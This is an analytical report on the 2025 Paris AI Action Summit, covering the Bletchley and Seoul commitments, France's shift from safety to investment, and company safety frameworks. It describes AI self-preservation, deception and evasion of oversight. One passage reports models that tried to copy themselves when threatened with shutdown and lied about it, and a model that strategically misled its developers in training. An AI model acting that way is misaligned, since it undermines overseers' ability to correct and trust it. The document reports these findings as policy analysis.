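# The Sidelining of Safety at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

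## The first two AI summits and what governments agreed there

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It focused on investment, adoption and public benefit, whereas the first two summits, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, had focused on the dangers of the most capable AI models. Semafor reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) that more than 60 governments, including China's, signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

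### How governments make a summit declaration

Whether Paris pushed safety aside depends on what governments had agreed before it and how much such agreements matter. A summit declaration is a public statement of intent with no legal force, and a government that signs one and then does nothing faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats such declarations as soft law.

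The host government sets the agenda, chooses whom to invite and leads the drafting of the declaration. Other governments negotiate over the wording, often through "sherpas" (the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government), and each decides whether to sign. Companies, academics and campaign groups attend and speak, but Natorski points out that only governments signed the summits' declarations. Nobody is in charge between summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, describes an improvised series with no secretariat, in which the focus has largely followed each host's national priorities.

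On 5 February 2025 the Council of the European Union asked member states whether they authorised the European Commission to endorse the Paris statement on the Union's behalf (*Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It filed the request under "Approval of an NBI", short for non-binding instrument. Two days later it sent national delegations the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with a minor change to the title. The text was "to be adopted" in Paris, and by the time leaders arrived, the main open question was who would sign it.

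A declaration is therefore decent evidence of what the host wanted to discuss and what the signatories would accept, but much poorer evidence of what anyone will do. Each host starts more or less afresh, so no one at the next summit is responsible for following up on earlier promises unless the new host takes them up. This matters a good deal for Paris because several promises made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit.

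### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain chose the subject of the first summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that British governments had for years preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, who would each oversee its use in their own sector. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 strengthened the worry that this was not enough. Rishi Sunak's government responded by calling the summit and setting up an AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their risks. It still declined to regulate how companies develop those models. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. Other countries followed, and some of these institutes have since changed their names.

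About 150 people met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with three paragraphs on the benefits of AI for health, education and development, and on familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and human rights. It turns to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph, defining it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also includes narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm. It contains no fixed measure of size or skill,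 so the class of models it covers changes as the technology does.

The signatories said the risks of these models could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase is diplomatic language for what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in a way that people cannot readily correct. The signatories attributed the problem partly to the models' capabilities, which were not fully understood and were therefore hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought frontier systems might also amplify disinformation. In the passage's best-known words, they warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

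The Bletchley Declaration's commitments on frontier risk are modest by comparison. The signatories' central promise was to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Governments would identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, updating it as capabilities grew. Each would also develop policies in proportion to those risks, cooperating where appropriate and accepting that national approaches might differ. These policies would include more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside government. The signatories gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but set no deadlines and no level of risk that a model must not exceed.

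The Bletchley summit's more practical results were outside its declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all the countries present welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the group writing it, with advisers from the participating countries. The report became the International AI Safety Report.

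On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, without China, met AI companies and agreed on a plan for testing new models. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers called the plan a joint agreement to test frontier models both before and after release. The details in that statement and in the chair's summary are less firm. Countries committed to develop state-led testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. These details seem a more reliable guide to what the parties had promised.

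Participants also discussed bolder ideas and agreed to return to them at the Korean and French summits. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or that officials should test models early in training. One participant suggested that AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". None of this was agreed policy, and the summary is the host's own account of the discussion, but it records an expectation that Paris would take the safety talks further.

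The same document records that participants held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", and that some thought the effects of existing AI on democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent as frontier risk. The summit declared both worth pursuing, so a later host with different priorities could reopen the question without contradicting the declaration. France, however, accepted its turn as host in terms of frontier risk. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed joint work to "respond to the risks that certain Frontier AI models could cause".

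### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second, smaller summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers in person on the second. The summit produced four documents relevant to the Paris summit. They are easy to confuse because they share a name, a date or a theme.

| Document | Date | Who adopted it | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as joint goals |
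| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks from frontier AI, with sections on innovation and inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Published safety frameworks and limits on risk |

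The leaders' declaration at Seoul had already shifted away from specific frontier harms before the Paris summit. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian Department of Industry, leaders describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They support the new safety institutes and recognise the particular responsibility of companies that develop frontier AI. They also call for bridging digital divides, cultural and linguistic diversity, and "environmentally sustainable development and use of technology". They refer to a "broad range of risks" but do not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. Joe Biden's administration and Sunak's government both signed the declaration.

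The Washington think tank CSIS reported in *The AI Seoul Summit* that some observers thought the topics added at Seoul had diluted what made Bletchley unique among many AI meetings. CSIS saw "some merit" in this criticism but still considered the summit important, mainly because of developments among the safety institutes. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes, and the European Union suggested that its AI Office would serve the same function.

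The Statement of Intent was meant to connect these bodies. Its signatories declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. Possible steps included sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents, exchanging tests and data, and building common technical resources. By early 2025, according to Velasco and colleagues, the resulting network linked the institutes or equivalent bodies of nine countries with the EU's AI Office.

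The strongest language on risk from the Seoul summit is in the ministers' statement, issued the day after the leaders' declaration. The Bletchley signatories had mentioned biotechnology and "issues of control" in general terms, but the ministers described specific capabilities. They wrote that severe risks could arise if a model gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Such risks could also arise if a model was able to escape human oversight, or showed a "propensity" to do so, whether by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or "autonomous replication and adaptation". Autonomous replication means that a system makes working copies of itself without a person's permission. By including "propensity", the ministers covered what a model tends to do as well as what it could do if asked.

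The ministers also went beyond Bletchley on what governments should do. They recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risk, promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed in their countries, and helping to identify risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which a developer may not build or release a model without safeguards. The Seoul statement also has substantial sections on innovation and inclusivity, but broadening the agenda did not require governments to be vaguer about danger.

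China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not join the sharper agreement that ministers reached in Seoul, although its officials took part in the meeting in person, as MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, welcomed China's part in the talks but did not explain why it was not among the signatories. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico was a new signatory. China could not have signed the Seoul leaders' declaration because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' day. Bletchley was therefore the only one of the first three summits to produce a declaration with both American and Chinese support. The United States supported the Seoul texts but not the Paris statement,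 which China did support.

Companies signed the fourth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, and firms from the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, also signed, although China did not sign the ministers' text.

The core of the Commitments is a promise by each company to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks it will test for, what level of risk will make it act, and what it will do. Under the full text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company assesses a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which the risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards,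 explains how it chose them and gives concrete examples. It describes the safeguards that will keep a model below those thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

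Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, which weakens that last promise, though its wording is stronger than anything the governments undertook for themselves. Companies should take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company may later change its approach if it explains why in public, and it may withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information. It must describe "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so it can answer that they do not. The Commitments do not assign any outside body to check compliance. They were useful because they put each company's plan in writing, so that others could compare it with the company's conduct.

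### What was due by Paris

Seoul left three pieces of work with the French summit as their deadline. The promises behind them were far from equal in strength.

The firmest commitment was the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. It specified who had to act, what they had to produce and when, so anyone could check whether they had kept it. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records more organisations signing up as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

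The final version of Bengio's report was also due. An interim edition had appeared in time for Seoul, and ministers wrote that they looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". Of the three promises, this was the most likely to be kept if priorities changed, because it depended far more on the report's writing group than on the next host's goodwill.

Governments themselves owed proposals on risk thresholds. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could produce such risks. The British press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but in the statement itself ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris.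 They named no lead country or drafting group. This was the most important of the three items, because shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard by which to judge the companies' own. It was also the easiest to drop, since no single government would have broken a promise if no proposals appeared.

### Three tests of whether Paris sidelined safety

Much of the argument about whether the Paris summit sidelined safety comes from people using "sidelined" to mean different things. It helps to apply three tests separately, because a summit can pass one and fail another. For example, companies may publish every framework they promised while leaders sign a statement that ignores safety, or leaders may sign a strongly worded statement and then do nothing.

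One test of whether Paris sidelined safety is how much of the official programme the host gave to frontier risk, at what level of seniority it was discussed, and what else was on the agenda. It is fairer to compare Paris with both Bletchley and Seoul, because almost any broader summit would look like a retreat from Bletchley alone, and Seoul had already broadened the series with American and British consent. Frontier risk could also take up a smaller share of a larger programme without being excluded from it.

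The Paris summit can also be judged by what governments wrote about frontier risk in the closing statement and what they undertook to do about it. The standard comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which described what that harm might consist of. Some caution is needed in applying this standard, because the declaration that leaders signed in Seoul left out the specifics, although their ministers supplied them a day later.

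The last test is whether the thresholds, the frameworks and the report arrived on time, and whether governments at Paris did anything with them. A failure here would probably be the hardest of the three to excuse. A new host is free to choose its own themes and wording, but France had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, whose dates referred to France's own summit.

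## How France changed the agenda, 2024 to February 2025

France was arguing for a different kind of summit before the Seoul meeting. In March 2024 a government-appointed commission gave President Emmanuel Macron its advice on AI policy. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI. Bouverot later organised the Paris summit, and much of the summit's agenda appears in outline in the commission's report.

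### The French AI commission, March 2024

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is mainly a plan for France to catch up economically. The commissioners put American investment in AI at 20 times France's and asked for €5 billion a year in public money for five years. They estimated that AI could raise France's annual output by €250 billion to €420 billion within a decade. As a warning against holding back, they pointed to imperial China, which in their account shut out foreign trade and technology and then fell far behind Europe.

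The commissioners dealt with the dangers of AI in a chapter titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". Their answer to whether people should be afraid of AI was "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." They compared AI with the railways, where early fears that the speed of trains would blind passengers proved groundless, but trains did cause accidents and governments had to respond.

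The commissioners wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search would. They relied on a RAND Corporation study that covered only biological attacks, so it cannot support their claim about physical and chemical weapons. Because the study used early models, it is also a poor guide to later ones.

The commissioners were more careful about the most extreme risks. They wrote that no existing AI threatened humanity and that such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so these could not be "the alpha and omega" of French policy. But they also thought these prospects called for vigilance, so they wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems itself. Later in the same chapter, they advised preparing for machines that surpass people in many areas. The bad future they described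 there included weakened democracy, displaced workers and a few companies holding the best technology, but not loss of control over AI.

The commission wanted governments to found a World AI Organization at the summit France was due to host. States would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies, civil society and others would share the rest. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, and assess the state of knowledge much as the UN's climate panel does. The commission also proposed an international fund of about €500 million a year for AI projects in the public interest. In addition, it proposed cooperation on computing power for developing countries, open innovation, the future of work, and "safe and secure AI systems". These topics and global governance closely match the five themes France later gave the summit.

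Under the safety heading, the commission proposed that countries align their standards and evaluation methods, both to protect users and to create a climate of trust "favorable to the development of AI business models". The commissioners noted that arguments about existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley, and that France had stressed the benefits of AI there too, so French reservations about that summit's emphasis dated from the summit itself.

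### From "safety" to "action"

Macron put Bouverot in charge of the summit the same month the report appeared, according to the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). During the Seoul summit in May, which he attended by video, he also gathered technology leaders at the Élysée Palace. He promised them that "the city of lights will become the city of artificial intelligence" (Davies, 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*).

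By July the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit. Bouverot explained the change in an interview with the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said that talk of safety tends to focus on the risks, and so tends to "sort of prevent people from being on the front foot". After two summits, she added, the organisers also wanted to show people that "you're not just meeting to meet".

The second reason was compatible with a summit on frontier risk. Governments had left Seoul aiming to propose risk thresholds, and agreeing on some would have counted as action. Only the first reason was an objection to safety as a subject. Elsewhere in the interview, Bouverot asked what red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and frontier models meant for "citizens around the world", and said she would rather discuss cancer detection, education and climate.

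Bouverot said the organisers would "take stock" of the existing voluntary commitments, but she wanted no new ones. When the host objected that nobody checks voluntary commitments, she agreed that this was a weakness and suggested technical standards, with companies publishing how they measured up to them. This would arguably demand more of companies than another round of promises, but standards take years to write, and the companies' safety frameworks were due in seven months.

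Bouverot made the "front foot" remark in an interview on 19 July 2024, although *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), an analysis for the website Tech Policy Press, quoted it days before the summit as if it were recent. The interview took place before Donald Trump's election victory and half a year before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Western governments and investors with a cheap, powerful model, so neither event can explain the new name.

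The Paris agenda, unlike Bletchley's, did not mention loss of control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot explained why in her best-known statement: "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought Bletchley had come at "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new and had captured the public imagination.

Bouverot was right if she meant that no AI system had yet escaped human control in the real world, but as a statement about the evidence this was too strong, even at the time. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, placed several leading models in a fictional scenario that threatened them with shutdown. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes gave false answers when the researchers asked about it. The same month, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood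 Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. The researchers had staged these situations and the copying attempts failed, so the results are weak evidence about how likely a real loss of control is, but they are fairly direct evidence of the "propensity" to evade oversight that ministers, including France's, had listed among severe risks at Seoul. Bouverot was setting aside a risk that her own government had recognized twice in the past year, at Seoul and in a May 2024 joint declaration with China that, according to Neuillé, addressed existential risks from AI.

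### Five themes and what "trust" covered

From the summer of 2024, the organisers worked through five groups, each led by its own envoy, with more than 700 participants in all. The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* sets out their plans.

| Theme | Envoy | Main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A platform for shared datasets, open models and tools |
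| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs; commitments from employers |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption, infrastructure, copyright and reliable news |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Technical tools and common standards for safety and security; misuse; disinformation |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | Better coordination of existing international initiatives |

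The organisers placed safety under the theme of trust, where Poupard, a former head of France's national cybersecurity agency, led a group of more than 20 states, the European Commission, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. In the press kit, the organisers called safety and security "central to trust" and presented the group's work as a continuation of the earlier summits. They wrote that work on a scientific consensus had begun at Bletchley, and that the next step was to develop open technical tools that anyone could use and common standards that would encourage "high levels of safety and security".

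The more specific plans of Poupard's group covered AI's effect on cybersecurity, the "serious risks" that could come from malicious use, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. The group would also take stock of companies' existing safety commitments. Its agenda therefore included one part of frontier risk, misuse by people, but nothing about loss of control or risk thresholds. The press kit's closest phrase to loss of control is in the section on public interest AI, where Tisné writes that "society must remain in control", referring to collective choices over jobs, medicine and equal opportunity.

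The omission of thresholds is harder to explain than the omission of loss of control, for which Bouverot at least gave a reason. Thresholds would have applied equally to misuse, which the organisers accepted as a serious risk, and would have fitted easily into a programme built around standards.

France also dropped its own commission's boldest proposal, a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards for AI developers. By early 2025 the organisers wrote that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and that countries should coordinate the bodies they already had. The summit therefore followed the commission's March 2024 report only in part, keeping its emphasis on benefits and access.

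### The programme on 10 and 11 February 2025

France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the foreign ministry's page on the event, describes a week of scientific and cultural events leading up to two main days at the Grand Palais. The first day was an open forum for governments, companies, researchers, campaigners and artists. Heads of state and government met on the second day, while investors and businesses gathered at Station F, a start-up centre across the city.

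Bouverot opened the forum by saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", as Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a critical commentary from a London defence think tank. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gave the keynote, which Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* summarises as a call for human-centred AI and for policy based on science and pragmatism. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the forum that AI "can't flourish if there is a fragmented regulatory environment", as Computer Weekly reported, and predicted the beginning of "a golden age of innovation".

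Some of the guests had great influence over frontier AI. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from a US-India business forum, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith as well as Pichai. The political leaders included US Vice President JD Vance, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, German Chancellor Olaf Scholz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. On the first day, Macron also hosted a meeting of European leaders and company heads at the Élysée, according to the European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné*. France could have raised thresholds or loss of control at the highest level if it had wanted to.

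Macron closed the first day with a speech about investment. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), the official transcript, records his announcement of €109 billion of private money, French and foreign, for AI in France. Much of it was for data centres. He said that, allowing for the size of the two markets, the sum matched recent announcements in the United States. He did not name any, but the obvious comparison was Stargate, the private project that Trump had presented in January with a budget of $500 billion over four years. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so the two figures are similar per head. Both were also promises for "the years to come". Macron did not break the total down by investor or by year, so it is better evidence of what he wanted the summit to achieve than of what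 anyone would spend.

The rest of the speech was a pitch to investors. France had identified 35 sites for data centres. It generated most of its electricity from nuclear power and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Macron offered "plug, baby, plug" as an alternative to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". He urged European companies to buy European AI and praised a recent deal between the maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars and Mistral AI, France's leading developer of AI models. He promised to simplify regulation and to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral. Hallam (2025), in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, linked the promise to fears that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

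Macron also promised to protect copyright, children and human creativity, and said that leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day. He did not mention frontier risk. One speech to investors is limited evidence, but this was his main address on the opening day of a summit in a series that was originally about AI safety.

Von der Leyen followed on 11 February with an EU plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The first provisions of the EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law anywhere, had taken effect only nine days earlier, on 2 February. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis from an American research group, found that European leaders had made competition their main focus. They might instead have used the summit to promote the law abroad.

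The largest initiative outside industry was Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest. It was to develop public datasets, such as ones in languages that AI companies neglect, and to support smaller models and local talent outside the few countries that dominate AI. Bouverot cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, as an example of what public data can do. AlphaFold depended on a database that biologists had filled over decades. She planned for governments to supply half of the foundation's money, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each. Before the summit she had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years, or €500 million a year, the amount her commission had recommended for its international fund. Current AI started with $400 million, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Summit*. This was a real commitment, but it was far short of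 the target and very small compared with the sums for data centres.

### The case for a broader summit

France had substantial reasons for widening the agenda, and they do not depend on thinking that frontier risk is imaginary.

One argument for broadening the agenda concerned who was taking part. In the press kit, the organisers counted only seven countries that belonged to all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that belonged to none. Leaders of just ten countries, plus the EU, had signed the Seoul Declaration. For Paris, the organisers expected almost 100 countries, with India as co-chair. A country with no frontier AI developer or testing institute has little to contribute to a discussion of thresholds and little reason to attend one. Bouverot said in the Washington AI Network interview that officials and campaigners around the world kept asking her for access to computing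 power, data and practical training. International rules on AI will work only if these countries accept them, and they may be readier to do so if they have already gained something from the process.

Another reason was that AI was already doing less dramatic harm. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had made this argument in London on the opening day of the Bletchley summit, asking whether a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, argued that talk of existential harm had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little to act on immediately. By contrast, governments could do something about jobs, discrimination or energy use. The French organisers cited a forecast that the AI industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and set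 up a Coalition for Sustainable AI to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact.

The French also worried that AI was "concentrated in a small circle of private actors", nearly all of them foreign, which left most countries dependent on systems they could neither inspect nor replace. A summit series in which a few governments negotiated over frontier models with the few companies that build them did nothing to change this and may have strengthened the companies' position. France's answer was open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a hospital or government in another country can run the model on its own machines and adapt it. But nobody can recall published weights if the model later turns out to be dangerous, which is a reason for more attention to thresholds before release.

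These are good arguments for giving frontier risk a smaller share of a bigger programme, and the summit had some success on these terms. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported worries about deregulation, but also agreement that Paris had "opened more room for competing visions of AI". But the arguments do not justify leaving out all work on thresholds and loss of control. More than 20 states were already discussing safety in Poupard's group, and a few sessions on either subject would not have kept any country out or taken money from Current AI.

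### National industry as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that France broadened the summit to help its own AI industry. The organisers acknowledged part of this. On 5 February 2025 Bouverot told a parliamentary committee that the summit had "a clear economic objective", which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she also called it an opportunity to promote French companies and products. The press kit has four pages on France's attractions, including tax credits, cheap electricity and faster permits for data centres, before the main chapter on the summit.

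France had already acted on this interest in late 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the EU's AI Act during negotiations. Neuillé recounts the argument that the law's direction could be "lethal" for Mistral and other promising European companies, and says France voted for the law only after winning amendments. Mistral, worth more than $6 billion by the time of the summit, was France's best hope of competing with American developers. It had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so a strict public review of the signatories in Paris would have included Mistral.

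In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened the industrial argument by releasing a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a much lower cost. Bouverot told the parliamentary committee that it proved open source could be a cheaper and more competitive route for newcomers, and that Mistral had chosen the same route. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, was warier, pointing out that DeepSeek had not published all its data and that states could exploit open source for political or strategic ends. The organisers had settled on the new name and the five themes months before the release, so DeepSeek can help explain the urgency of Macron's speech but not the decision to move away from safety.

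Critics inferred that France had demoted safety to help its industry. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought the organisers were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suspected that France was signalling to companies that it would not burden them with obligations. Their inference is reasonable, given the lobbying over the AI Act, but neither Bouverot's public statements nor the official plans confirm that the organisers left out thresholds or loss of control to protect Mistral or attract investors.

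Some evidence also counts against the industrial explanation. France spent a year promoting a foundation to give away data and tools, and announced a national institute for evaluating AI a few days before the summit. A government interested only in its own companies would be unlikely to do either. The commission had already expressed scepticism about extreme risk in its report, alongside its economic ambitions, and Bouverot repeated it when she had no investors to please. It seems most likely that investment was prominent on the main stage because of industrial policy, and that the organisers left out loss of control largely because they did not believe in it. None of their public statements explains why the thresholds were missing.

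## What became of the safety work that was due by Paris

Bengio's group published its report on time, and ten of the sixteen companies that had signed up in Seoul met their commitments at least in part. But governments do not appear to have brought any shared risk thresholds to Paris. France had little control over most of this, since the companies had made their promises to Britain and South Korea, and British officials ran the report's secretariat. France did control what the summit did with the work, and its record there is weaker.

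### Company safety frameworks

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published safety frameworks by the end of May 2024, so they had little new to do. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the only other company to have published one by September 2024 was Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models and was not among the original sixteen.

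The clearest public count at the deadline came from the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that graded the companies in its "Seoul Commitment Tracker". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists six companies as having fully met the commitments by that count, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. In a press release of 19 February, the Midas Project (2025) named Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral among the ten that had not fully met the commitments. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It considered all the risk thresholds vague.

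The grades are one group's opinion, and the ten companies that missed something were in different positions. Mistral had no framework. Meta had published one the week before the summit, but it promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google updated its framework the same week, adding that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other companies adopting similar ones.

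Few companies caught up after the deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research nonprofit that first proposed such frameworks, still counts twelve in December. Ten of the twelve were among the sixteen original signatories, which left six signatories without a framework, the same number that had fallen short in February. Companies that had no framework by the Paris summit seem to have felt little pressure to produce one afterwards.

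Mistral and Samsung were among the eight signatories without a framework in late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, were too. Chinese companies have since signed a separate safety commitment organised by a national industry alliance, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), but this does not replace the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

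The most recent count, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers fewer companies. It checked nine leading developers up to 3 June 2026, seven of which had signed the Commitments. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not. Nearly sixteen months after the summit, Mistral, the host country's leading AI company, still had not kept the clearest safety promise due there. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have seen a document that the public has not.

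Besides publishing a framework, companies had promised to set thresholds and to halt if safeguards fell short. Of the twelve frameworks METR studied, nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight set conditions for halting development. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, had neither. It dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. These are real harms, but most are not the severe risks the Commitments were about.

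The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

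Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are a little harsh on a young field. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and what the companies do may be better or worse. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a framework that allows almost any decision.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a danger line, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. Still, the Seoul text the companies signed allows revisions but makes no exception for what competitors do, so a pledge to stop only if others stop departs from it.

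The Commitments probably had more effect as a model for legislation. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The EU's Code of Practice sets out what a framework must contain.

### Risk thresholds

The governments' own task of proposing shared thresholds was harder. By the summit, the main work available on them was a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

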